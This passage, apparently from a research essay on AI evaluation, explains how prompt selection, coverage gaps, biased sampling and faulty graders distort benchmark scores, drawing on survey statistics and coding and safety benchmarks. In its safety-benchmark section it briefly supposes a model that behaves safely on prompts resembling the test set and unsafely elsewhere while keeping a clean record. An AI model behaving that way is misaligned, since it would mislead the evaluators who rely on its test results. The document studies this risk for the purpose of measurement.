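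Slower shifts matter more for a benchmark that stays in use for years. Over the period of the ChatGPT study, writing fell from 36% of use to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It attributes part of the change to winter holidays and part to an influx of casual users.

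These studies help estimate only one factor in the formula, the share of requests that a test set omits. They describe how common each kind of request is but not how well the models handled it, so a reader still can't determine the resulting bias.

### How the choice of prompts moves the score

Test authors select prompts for practical reasons and rarely decide to exclude part of the traffic. Each of these reasons tends to bias scores in a particular direction.

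Test sets usually start with prompts that are easy to grade, such as mathematics problems. This tends to leave out explanations and advice, which are among the most common things people get from Claude but usually have no checkable answer. The score will be too high if models do worse where success is hard to check, but it could be too low if the omitted requests are easier than the questions that replaced them. A request for a dinner recipe, for example, has no answer key but is much easier than a graduate physics question.

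Many authors discard prompts that every model gets right, because they don't help to separate models. This lowers scores and magnifies leads. Suppose models A and B both succeed on the same 800 of 1,000 candidate prompts. On the other 200, A succeeds on 100 and B on 80. Over the whole pool they score 90% and 88%. If only the 200 difficult prompts are kept, they score 50% and 40%, and A's lead grows from 2 points to 10. The order is still correct, but a customer who pays much more for model A because of the 10-point lead is overpaying.

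Sets made up of prompts that once made a model fail also lower the score, most of all for the model whose failures the testers collected, which makes comparisons with its competitors unfair. They can also create a false impression of progress. If an old model fails one time in ten on every request, purely by chance, and testers save 100 requests on which they saw it fail, a new model with the same failure rate would pass about 90 of them. The developer might then conclude that it had fixed the problem. Real failures are seldom that random, but developers can easily correct for this effect by running the old model on the saved prompts again and comparing the new model with that result instead of the original failures.

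A fully specified prompt contains everything needed to complete the task. Users leave out details, and a model that has to guess them will sometimes guess wrong, so fully specified test prompts raise scores.

Single-turn prompts, where the test ends after the model's first reply, could make a score too high or too low. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or an article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth. A model may lose track of instructions over 13 rounds, which a single-turn test would miss. But the user also has a dozen chances to correct a poor first draft, which a single-turn test would count as a failure.

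A test set made up mostly of English prompts gives too high a score to any model that is weaker in other languages. The error is larger for models with a larger gap between English and other languages, so it also distorts comparisons between models. The share of requests it leaves out may well be growing. OpenAI reports that by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

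An old test set can leave out requests in several of these ways at once, because it reflects the topics, languages and products of its time. Anthropic notes in its June 2026 report that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long-running tasks that the model carries out with tools. A set of questions and answers from the earlier period omits those tasks, and probably overstates the ability of models that answer well but lose track of what they are doing in a long task.

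Some of these steps raise the score and others lower it, so their combined effect may be small for one model and large for another. Knowing the direction of one step's effect is therefore not enough to correct a published score.

### When a difficult or narrow set is the right choice

A researcher testing whether a new model can prove theorems that the last one could not does not need a proportional sample of recipe requests. Prompts that all models pass cannot reveal progress, so omitting them saves money and loses nothing for this purpose. Prompts that a model previously failed are useful for checking a repair, and prompts written to provoke a forbidden output are the right ones for finding out whether the model can produce it.

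A narrow test set can also make results easier to interpret. If a coding model fails on a task with a complete description, the evaluator knows that the model could not write the fix. When the request is vague, the model may have failed because it programmed poorly or because it misunderstood what the user wanted, and these problems need different remedies.

These are good reasons to build test sets this way, but they do not justify reading the scores as rates of success in deployment. In the example with 200 difficult prompts, model A's score of 50% correctly measures its performance on difficult prompts, but it cannot be used to predict how many users the model will satisfy.

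### Coding tasks rewritten as users write them

The most direct recent evidence about coverage comes from software. The SWE-bench family of benchmarks takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and report problems with it. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request with automated tests that check whether a model's changes to the code succeed. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 1,229 of these task descriptions with 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents.

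They found that 88% of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks contained so little. The rest added information such as how to reproduce the fault, what software the user was running, or what the program should have done. Most users (87%) wrote casually, while most benchmark descriptions (94%) were formal.

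To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues changed the descriptions of 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but kept the code, the correct fix and the tests the same. They split each description into types of information and had a language model rewrite the pieces in the style of the real requests. They then removed information until the mixture matched what users provide. Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times.

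All seven did worse on the realistic version. Their scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points (6.4 on average), or 10.3% to 16.2% of the original scores. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points). If 88% of requests are this sparse and the rest resemble the original descriptions, the formula gives a bias from this source of about 0.88 × 6.4 = 5.6 points.

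Since the losses were roughly proportional, most of the ranking stayed the same. Six of the models kept their order, and one, MiMo V2.5 Pro, moved from fourth place to second. It scored 49.1% to Qwen3.7 Plus's 50.1% on the original descriptions, and 44.0% to 43.5% on the realistic ones. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between these two models shifted by 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3. Their average scores imply a shift of only 1.5 points, however, so the evidence for this reversal is weaker than the interval suggests, and much weaker than the evidence for the losses.

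Further tests on four of the models traced the cause mainly to missing information. Rewriting descriptions in a casual style without removing information made no difference on average for bug fixes and lowered the score by 1.8 points for features, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. For bug fixes, removing reproduction steps, details of the user's software and incidental information together lowered the score by 1.8 points, and removing the statement of what the program should do lowered it by another 8.0. For features, leaving out the reason for wanting the feature had the largest effect, lowering the score by 3.4 points on average. Only about 5% of real requests contained either of these two pieces of information. A test developer who tried to make the benchmark realistic by copying users' informal tone, the more visible difference, would therefore have missed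 the omissions that lowered the score.

Part of the loss may come from the scoring. The tests still check for the behaviour described in the original report, so when the request no longer mentions that behaviour, a model can write a reasonable fix that fails them. A real user might have accepted the fix or explained the problem in the next message, but Kim and colleagues' design doesn't allow follow-up messages. They also did not test the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which may be better at inferring what a user left out. Because they kept the benchmark's tasks, they measured only the effect of sparse descriptions. The jobs that developers give to agents may also be easier or harder than the problems reported on GitHub, and that difference could add to the bias or offset it.

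### Harmful prompts and ordinary chat

Safety benchmarks leave out different things. AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used collections of 520 and 400 prompts that ask for harmful content. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) compared both with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Public collections like this one and WildChat are used as substitutes for current traffic, which companies keep private.

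Kaur measured similarity in two ways. One scores two texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. The other uses a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by the word method and 0.19 by the neural one. Their similarity to the user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

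Requests for bomb instructions are unlikely to resemble ordinary chat, and prompts in a narrow set will nearly always resemble each other more than they resemble varied traffic. Kaur concludes from the comparison only that the two benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, and the benchmarks could be close to those, as their designers intended. Nobody can check, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur argues that building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks. The coverage formula supports that view, because for a claim about attackers, the relevant W is the share of real attacks that resemble nothing in the set, and that share is currently unknown.

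Similar wording also doesn't reliably predict similar results, as Ailem and colleagues' benchmarks showed. A model might refuse harmful requests equally well in many unfamiliar forms, in which case their distance from the test prompts wouldn't matter, or it might refuse the benchmark's phrasing and comply with a paraphrase. Kaur points out that, in the extreme case, a model could behave safely on everything resembling the test prompts and unsafely on almost everything else, and still have a clean test record. Ruling that out requires evidence that safe behaviour carries over from one kind of prompt to another. Kaur recommends reporting how consistent a model is across rewordings of the same request, and how much more often new types of attack succeed than known ones.

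### Qualities of a conversation that benchmarks do not score

A prompt set can contain the right requests and still leave out part of what users care about if nobody scores that part. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) audited 16 benchmarks cited as evidence about how well models serve their users' intentions. Two trained coders read each benchmark's documentation and, with close agreement, rated the benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight qualities, such as whether it measures how a model handles an unclear request or keeps track of what a user said earlier.

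None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a reply helps the user to check it, for example by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Only τ-bench even partly covered whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer. It tests agents that use tools and follow company policies while serving a customer. The first omission is serious for the customer service company, because a wrong answer that a customer can easily check does less damage than one that looks authoritative. A benchmark that records only whether the answer was right gives both the same score.

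Test sets built from real users' prompts have the same problem. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies to their own questions, received credit for four of the eight qualities. Arena-Hard, which selects difficult prompts from the Arena, received credit for one. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations and includes chat histories of up to five turns, but it applies its checklist to a single reply. A developer could therefore match the mix of topics in real traffic exactly and still measure only the part of each conversation that one graded reply captures.

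Vishwarupe and colleagues took the qualities in their audit largely from research on how people interact with computers, and they accept that a list based on other safety research would produce a different audit. They also answer the objection that tests of single replies are the only kind that laboratories can repeat cheaply and compare with each other. They agree that comparability matters, and propose preserving it by keeping the software and instructions around the model the same while varying the model.

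Their small experiment suggests that this surrounding setup can affect models very differently. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout with four sets of instructions, and coders who did not know which instructions a model had received rated the 180 resulting transcripts. Instructions to help users verify answers raised Claude's average rating for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets. The two models therefore look nearly equal on this quality with plain instructions, but would differ widely in a product that includes the verification instructions.

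## What enlarging a prompt set does and does not fix

The usual remedy for a doubtful test score is to run more prompts. If the extra prompts come from the same sampling frame as the old ones, they make the score more precise but leave its bias unchanged.

### The bias floor

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from one frame, and write v for the variance of a single result. The variance of the score is v/n, so

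mean squared error = bias² + v/n.

Only the second term depends on n. In the earlier example, the test set covers 60% of a product's traffic, and the model's success rate is 0.90 on the covered requests but 0.80 over all requests. The bias is therefore 0.10, and v is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. With 100 prompts, the mean squared error is 0.0100 + 0.0009 = 0.0109, and the typical error, its square root, is 0.104. With 10,000 prompts, the typical error is 0.100, about 4% lower.

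The error from bias and the error from chance are equal when n is v/bias², which is nine prompts here. Any larger set has more error from bias than from chance. If the bias were only 0.01, they would be equal at 900 prompts, and a set of several thousand might be worth the money.

| Prompts | Standard error | Typical error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true mean | Random requests of equal value |
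|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.050 | 0.112 | 50% | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.104 | 9% | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.100 | practically 0 | 15.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | practically 0 | 16.0 |

### Confidence intervals around the wrong value

The fourth column of the table uses an approximation from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, takes an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate and writes b for the bias divided by the standard error. The chance that the interval contains the truth is then

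Φ(2 − b) − Φ(−2 − b),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. With no bias, the result is the usual 95%. With 100 prompts in the example, b is 0.10/0.03 = 3.3 and the chance is about 9%. (Adding up the exact probabilities of the possible scores gives 12%, because the bell curve is only roughly right for so few prompts.) With 1,000 prompts, b is 10.5 and the interval almost never contains the true mean.

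The interval misses the true value more often as the set grows because it narrows while its centre stays near 0.90. Meng notes that small samples give some protection, since their intervals are wide enough to include the true value fairly often despite the bias. He calls the general problem, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate, the Big Data Paradox.

A larger set can also make the company more likely to choose the worse model. In the earlier comparison of two models, A leads by 2 points on the covered requests, but B is better by 1.6 points over all traffic. If their results overlap as they did in the paired comparison, A scores higher on about 73% of sets with 100 prompts and on 99% of sets with 1,000.

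### How many random requests a biased set is worth

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error as the sample at hand. A random sample of m deployment requests has a mean squared error of 0.80 × 0.20/m, or 0.16/m. Setting this equal to the error of the biased set gives

m = 0.16/(0.01 + 0.09/n).

The denominator is always greater than 0.01, so m never reaches 16. No number of prompts from this frame can estimate the model's success in deployment as well as 16 randomly chosen real requests could. The first few prompts are at least as good as the same number of random requests, and at n = 7 the two kinds of sample are equally good. After that, each additional covered prompt adds less information than a random request would, and soon it adds almost none.

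For any frame, the effective size can be at most σ²/bias², where σ² is the variance of results over the whole population. Halving the bias therefore quadruples this ceiling. If σ² is 0.16, the ceiling is 64 for a bias of 5 points and 1,600 for a bias of 1 point.

Suppose the company has a benchmark score from 10,000 covered prompts and also grades 100 real requests picked at random. The random sample has a typical error of 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the benchmark. Pooling all 10,100 results would give a typical error of 0.099, because nearly all of them come from the benchmark. If the company knew the size of the bias, the best weighting would be about 14% for the benchmark score and 86% for the random sample, which would reduce the typical error to 0.037. Meng similarly recommends giving small, high-quality datasets far more weight than their size suggests.

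### Meng's identity

Meng derives an exact expression for the error of any sample average, whether or not the sample is random. Let the population be the N requests that a product receives, of which n are in the test set. For each request, let R be 1 if it is in the test set and 0 if it isn't, and let G be 1 if the result is a success and 0 if it is a failure. E denotes the average over all N requests, so the fraction sampled is f = E[R] = n/N.

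The score is the number of successes in the set divided by the size of the set, which equals E[RG]/E[R]. Subtracting the true mean E[G] gives the error:

error = (E[RG] − E[R]·E[G])/E[R] = Cov(R, G)/f.

A covariance is the correlation between two variables multiplied by both of their standard deviations. Since R is 1 for a fraction f of the requests and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing ρ for the correlation between R and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G,

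error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls the first factor a measure of data quality, the second a measure of data quantity, and the third the difficulty of the problem. The correlation ρ is positive if the model handles the requests in the set better than it handles requests on average.

The identity holds however the tester chose the set, but it requires the recorded results to be correct and the test prompts to be among the deployment requests. It therefore doesn't cover exam questions that no user ever sends, although the formula with squared bias and variance still applies to them.

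Under simple random sampling, ρ is zero on average and its average square is 1/(N − 1), so with a million requests its magnitude is typically about 0.001. Suppose the test set is 10,000 of those million requests, all from the covered 60%. Then √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95 and σ is 0.4, so an error of 0.10 corresponds to a ρ of 0.025. Though small, this ρ is 25 times the typical value for a random sample, and it means a request the model handles well is 2.25 times as likely to be in the test set as one it handles badly.

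A tester can't calculate ρ from the test results, because R is 1 for every request in the set. To estimate either ρ or the success rate on omitted requests, the tester needs outside evidence, such as election results for a poll or a random sample of real requests for a benchmark.

### The 2016 election polls

Meng used the 2016 American presidential election to measure ρ. He compared each state's results with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, using only the 35,829 respondents who had voted according to voter records. Trump's supporters were less likely to be among the respondents, and ρ averaged about −0.005 for them. For Clinton's supporters it was close to zero.

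He then asked what a correlation of that size would do to all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign put together. By his own rough guess, they collected answers from up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Meng, in *Big Data and Small Surveys*, compares this to 2,300 polls with 1,000 respondents each. Setting the squared error in the identity equal to that of a random sample gives the effective sample size:

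m = f/((1 − f)ρ²) = (1/99) × 40,000 ≈ 404.

A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points, and one of 2.3 million would have a margin of less than a tenth of a point. Someone who mistook the pooled answers for a random sample would publish an interval that missed the true value by about 75 standard errors.

The figure of 400 illustrates how much harm a small correlation can do, but it doesn't measure the quality of the 2016 polls. Meng calculated the correlation from unweighted answers, while pollsters normally weight theirs. He also took it from a survey of about 0.03% of voters and applied it to a pool of 1%. By the identity, a correlation of −0.005 means the survey understated Trump's share by roughly 15 percentage points, but the pool by only 2.5. If the pool had been as biased as the survey, its correlation would have been about six times as large, and its 2.3 million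 answers would have been worth about ten random ones.

### Why the correlation grows with the fraction sampled

The identity seems to contradict the bias floor. Its middle factor shrinks as f grows, so a larger sample should have a smaller error. That would be true if ρ stayed the same, but when a tester keeps drawing from one frame, ρ grows. Rearranging the identity for a fixed bias gives

ρ = (bias/σ) × √(f/(1 − f)).

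For a million deployment requests, with all the prompts from the covered 60%:

| Prompts | Fraction sampled | Correlation ρ | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 600,000 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 divides the middle factor by ten and multiplies the correlation by ten. In the last row, the tester has run every covered request, and the error is unchanged. The correlation is small in the first row only because nearly all requests, covered and omitted alike, were outside the set. A reader can't use correlations to compare the quality of two prompt sets unless the sets sample similar fractions of the traffic.

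This also matters for what Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. The error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size equals √(N − 1) × ρ, where N is the population size. If ρ stays constant, this ratio grows with the square root of N, which suggests that a prompt set would represent a product with a billion requests much worse than one with a million.

One objection is that ρ need not stay constant. Suppose the product's traffic grows from one million requests to 100 million with the same mix, and the developer keeps the same 10,000 prompts. The score is still too high by 0.10. Since f has fallen by a factor of 100, ρ falls from 0.025 to 0.0025, and the ratio stays at 25. More traffic therefore doesn't increase the error by itself. The error could grow if the new users sent different kinds of request, because the omitted share would then grow.

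The law does hold if the sample grows in proportion to the population. With f and the frame fixed, ρ is constant, and both n and the ratio rise with N. The ratio rises because a random sample of size n gets more accurate as n grows, while the biased sample doesn't, as the formula for mean squared error shows.

Meng's evidence is consistent with either explanation. He regressed the logarithm of the ratio on the logarithm of the number of voters across the states. If the correlation were constant, the slope would be 0.5. He found a slope of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). But a national survey normally has more respondents in larger states, so the effects of population size and sample size can't be separated using the slope for Trump. Meng says it is an open problem how the correlation changes with population size in practice. Developers don't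 enlarge their prompt sets in proportion to traffic, so the bias is more useful for them to estimate.

### Vaccine surveys with hundreds of thousands of responses

In 2021, official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations gave researchers a rare chance to check very large surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a survey with Facebook that had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each wave. Both overestimated uptake. An Axios–Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses was very accurate, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA*.

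The study's preprint, *Are We There Yet?*, estimated that a week of the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 20 people, and later work cites 10. If half of all adults have had a vaccine dose, an effective sample size of 10 gives an error of about 16 percentage points. The survey invited a random sample of Facebook's active users each day, but the list it sampled from and nonresponse could both still cause bias, as with the *Literary Digest* poll.

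Surveys in other countries had similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India with the government's vaccination records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 responses and overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller had 2,700 responses and an average error of 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found that 29 had confidence intervals that excluded the benchmark rate.

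Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, agree in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but they object to judging it by that kind of estimate alone. They designed it to detect changes and compare places. They needed many responses to follow each large city or county separately, and a bias that changes slowly has little effect on a measured trend.

The main example is ranking the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021, the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the official one, with a Kendall correlation of 0.26 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Few people were eligible for a vaccine at that time and the states had similar rates, so they would have been hard to rank even with an unbiased survey. In simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's performance that day. By early May the states'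 rates had diverged and the correlation had reached 0.8. Matching the survey's performance in the summer would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people.

Over the same months, Meng's ρ for the survey rose, which on his interpretation means the data were getting worse. The same responses were as informative as a random sample of 20 people for estimating the national rate, but as one of thousands for ranking the states. An effective sample size applies only to the quantity being estimated. Likewise, a biased prompt set may be nearly useless for predicting a success rate but good for detecting a change.

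### Biased samples of rated chatbot responses

In September 2026, Kawano, Li and Parker published a demonstration with chatbot data in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models and rated every response for satisfaction from 1 to 100. At each turn, participants saw several responses and chose one to continue with. Chosen responses averaged 81.7 and rejected ones 54.1. Because all 68,371 responses have ratings, Kawano and colleagues could treat them as a product's complete traffic and compare any sample with the true average.

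Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a rejected response was about twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, then analysed these samples as if they were random. They set the strength of the selection so that the bias matched that of a typical online opt-in survey panel. A developer could easily end up with a sample biased in this way, since complaints and automatic flags often determine which conversations reach a human reviewer.

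When the sample contained 5% of all responses, the correlation between being in it and the rating was only 0.029 in absolute value. Even so, the estimated average would be roughly 3 to 4 points too low, as calculated from the two average ratings and the sampling rates. Over 100 repetitions in 63 subject areas, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages far less than 95% of the time. Combining the ratings with an automated judge's predictions doesn't help unless the analyst accounts for how the responses were selected, because the judge's errors differ between a biased sample and the rest of the responses.

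The experiment isolates the effect of selection well because the responses and ratings are real and nothing else changes between samples. But the strength of the selection was a design choice, so the size of the bias is not evidence about companies' actual review queues.

### The argument that no image test set is large enough

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) apply Meng's identity to computer vision in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*. They define the population as every image a model could receive. They cite a conservative estimate that a camera could capture at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Nobody can list these images and pick some at random, so developers gather photographs from search engines and other convenient sources. An image's chance of entering the set may then depend on how easy it is for the model.

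Goldman and Tsotsos set the correlation in the identity to its largest possible value. They find that, whatever the number of images, the mean squared error can be as high as σ². This is about 1/4, which would mean a typical error of 50 percentage points. They conclude that more images will not reduce the error.

This upper limit is not enough to support the conclusion, because it describes an extreme case, such as a test set made up entirely of images the model classifies correctly. The error of an ordinary set could still fall as the set grows. The bias floor supports the conclusion better, because if developers keep adding photographs from the same sources, chance errors shrink but the bias remains.

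They also argue that an estimate within 5 points of the truth requires at least half of all possible images. The calculation assumes a correlation of about 0.1 between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. At that correlation, testing half of all images is only as accurate as testing a random sample of 100. But the correlation can't be that high when the test set is a tiny fraction of all images. For a billion images out of 10²⁰ and a model that is right half the time, it can't exceed about three in a million. If the pool from which images are sampled has a bias of 3 points, a random sample of a few thousand would almost always give an estimate within 5 points of the truth.

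The argument is more convincing for the uses that concern Goldman and Tsotsos, where a developer must show that failures are extremely rare. If a safety standard permits one failure in 10,000 uses, a bias of 0.1 percentage points is ten times the permitted rate. Goldman and Tsotsos also accept that random samples are sometimes possible. A hospital could test a model on every X-ray it took in a year, and the result would apply to its future patients if its X-rays don't change much. Applying the result to other hospitals would also require assuming that their X-rays are similar.

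### More of the same and more kinds

A larger set reduces the bias if the new prompts come from traffic that the old set left out. Suppose the company has 1,000 prompts, all from the traffic its set already covers, and is considering several ways to add more. The omitted requests make up 40% of its traffic, and the model succeeds on 65% of them.

| Added prompts | How the company averages | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
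|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 9,000 covered | Plain average | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.100 |
| 100 omitted | Plain average | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| 100 omitted | Weighted 60/40 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 667 omitted | Plain average | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Adding 9,000 prompts of the kind already in the set barely reduces the typical error, while adding 100 of the missing kind reduces it by more than a fifth, or by four fifths if the company also weights the two groups by their share of traffic. Adding 667 of the missing kind gives the set the same 60/40 mix as the traffic, so the company doesn't need to weight the groups. These figures depend on the company sampling the missing kind at random and knowing how common it is.

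A developer can also add too many prompts of a new kind. If the omitted requests are easy to collect and the company adds 2,333 of them, they make up 70% of the set. The expected plain average is then 0.725, which is 7.5 points too low. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes a related problem with training data, using patient records from many hospitals. Adding another hospital's records may improve a model meant for one hospital, because it has more data to learn from, or make it worse, because the patients differ. The paper shows that adding a source can move the combined data further from the population of interest. The same can happen to a test set, so developers need to check each new source against the traffic before adding it.

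A developer who asks a language model to write ten variants of every prompt gets a set eleven times as large, but it may cover only the same kinds of request as before. Sampling error can also remain large when many variants come from a few originals, as Qiu found with mathematics templates. To reduce coverage error, the developer has to find out what users send that the set lacks, by looking at the traffic or asking people who have seen it.

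### Subgroups, changes over time and rare failures

A larger prompt set also helps when a developer wants separate results for many subjects. If 5% of a 1,000-prompt set concerns refunds, only 50 prompts test how the model handles them, and a 90% success rate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. A 10,000-prompt set with the same share would have 500 refund prompts and a standard error of 1.3 points. This gives a better estimate of how the model handles customers' refund requests if the prompts resemble those requests, even if the set as a whole has the wrong mix of subjects.

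Kawano and colleagues measured this improvement with random samples. One of their tests used a public collection of benchmark questions, divided into 34 types with a median of 250 questions each. When they sampled 10% of each type, the plain average for a type had a typical error of 8.2 points. The error fell to 5.6 points at 20% and 4.1 at 30%, and the intervals contained the true values about 94% to 95% of the time. For the PRISM ratings, increasing a random sample from 10% to 20% reduced the typical error in each subject area from 2.5 points to 1.7.

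A larger set can also help to track a product over time, for the reason Reinhart and Tibshirani give. Suppose a new version of model A improves by 3 points on both covered and omitted requests. Both versions' scores are 10 points too high, but the difference between them is correct, and a larger set makes that difference easier to distinguish from chance. If training improved only the covered requests, the set would still show a gain of 3 points when the gain in deployment was 1.8, and a larger set would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. Reusing a biased set to compare versions therefore requires evidence that the bias has stayed about the same, such as results from a small random sample of real requests for each version.

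Rare failures are another reason to use many prompts. A set of 500 will usually miss a failure that occurs once in every 1,000 requests the frame covers. Adding prompts makes such a failure more likely to appear, but only if the frame contains the requests that cause it. If a model gives dangerous advice only in long conversations, a set of single questions will not reveal the failure, however large the set is.

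## Measurement error, when testing records a different result from deployment

Suppose the customer service company solves its coverage problem by testing the model on 1,000 random requests from the traffic its product will receive. The score can still be wrong because of measurement error.

As before, let s(x) be the chance that the deployed model handles request x well, and w(x) the request's share of the traffic. Let r(x) be the chance that the test records a success on it. The bias of the score is then

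bias = Σ w(x)·(r(x) − s(x)),

where the sum runs over all requests. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer test has the same bias. Results that are too high and too low can also cancel out, which means that a score can be right on average even though many of the individual results are wrong.

### Answer keys and tests that reject correct work

A scorer can fail good replies and pass bad ones. Let a be the share of good replies that it fails and b the share of bad replies that it passes. For a model with a true success rate of p,

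recorded rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p.

If a scorer fails 5% of good replies (a) and passes 30% of bad ones (b), a model that serves 80% of requests well scores 82%. That is only 2 points too high, although the scorer is wrong about 10% of the replies. A model that serves 60% well scores 69%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 13 because the scorer's errors multiply every difference by 1 − a − b, which is 0.65 here. The models stay in the same order as long as a and b are the same for both.

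Wrongly failed replies matter more as models improve, because even a perfect model can't be expected to score above 1 − a. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, seems to have come close to this limit, rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions.

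That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The real limit is higher, because a model can pass a defective test by luck, for example by choosing the one function name that the test accepts. It might also have seen the original fix during training, and OpenAI gives such contamination as its other reason for abandoning the benchmark.

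OpenAI audited tasks that models fail, so it could find only tests that reject good work. Tests that accept bad work would show up among the tasks that models pass. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply to the rest of the set, and the audit doesn't show whether scores on the rest are too high. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Adding tasks from the same source would add defective tests in the same proportion. It is more useful to have experts check a random sample of both passes and failures. Their verdicts give estimates of a and b, and the evaluator can then solve the formula for the true rate:

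p = (recorded rate − b)/(1 − a − b).

### Disagreement between automated judges

Explanations and advice rarely have an answer key, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. The error rates a and b may then depend on which system wrote the reply. For instance, a judge that favours long answers will pass more bad replies from a wordy system than from a terse one, which can reverse the two systems' ranking.

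*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the Total Evaluation Error study, traced 73% of the variance in AILuminate scores to differences between judges. Most of that came from the choice of judge and judges' disagreements about particular items, and 12.4 percentage points came from judges reacting differently to the wording of the prompt. The total ranged from 68% to 83% depending on which judge the analysis left out. Differences between items within the same hazard category contributed another 20.8%. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, items accounted for about 80% of the variance.

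Averaging over three judges and three wordings, instead of using one of each, reduced the projected standard error on AILuminate by 49% but required nine times as many calls to the models. Using more judges and fewer items within the original budget reduced it by only 9%.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out what happens when a benchmark compares systems. A judge that is harsh on everyone lowers all the scores equally, so its harshness cancels out of the comparison. A judge's liking for one particular system does not. With nᵢ items and nⱼ judges, the error variance of a system's score relative to the others is

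σ²(system × item)/nᵢ + σ²(system × judge)/nⱼ + σ²(rest)/(nᵢ·nⱼ).

The first variance measures how much systems differ in which items suit them, and the second measures how much judges differ in which systems they favour. The second term doesn't depend on the number of items. Suppose scores run from 0 to 5, the first variance is 1, the second is 0.04, and the rest is negligible. With one judge and 100 items, the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.22 points. With one judge and 10,000 items it is still 0.20, while with four judges and 100 items it is 0.14. If an evaluator uses only one judge, that judge's preference for a system adds a fixed bias to the system's score.

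Anand fitted this model to 350,000 judgments of items from three public benchmarks and a set of items he had selected for separating systems well. He reported the results as a reliability coefficient like the one Hardy and colleagues used for agents. The coefficient's ceiling is the value it approaches as one judge grades more and more items.

| Items | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges | Current judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items |
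|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 |
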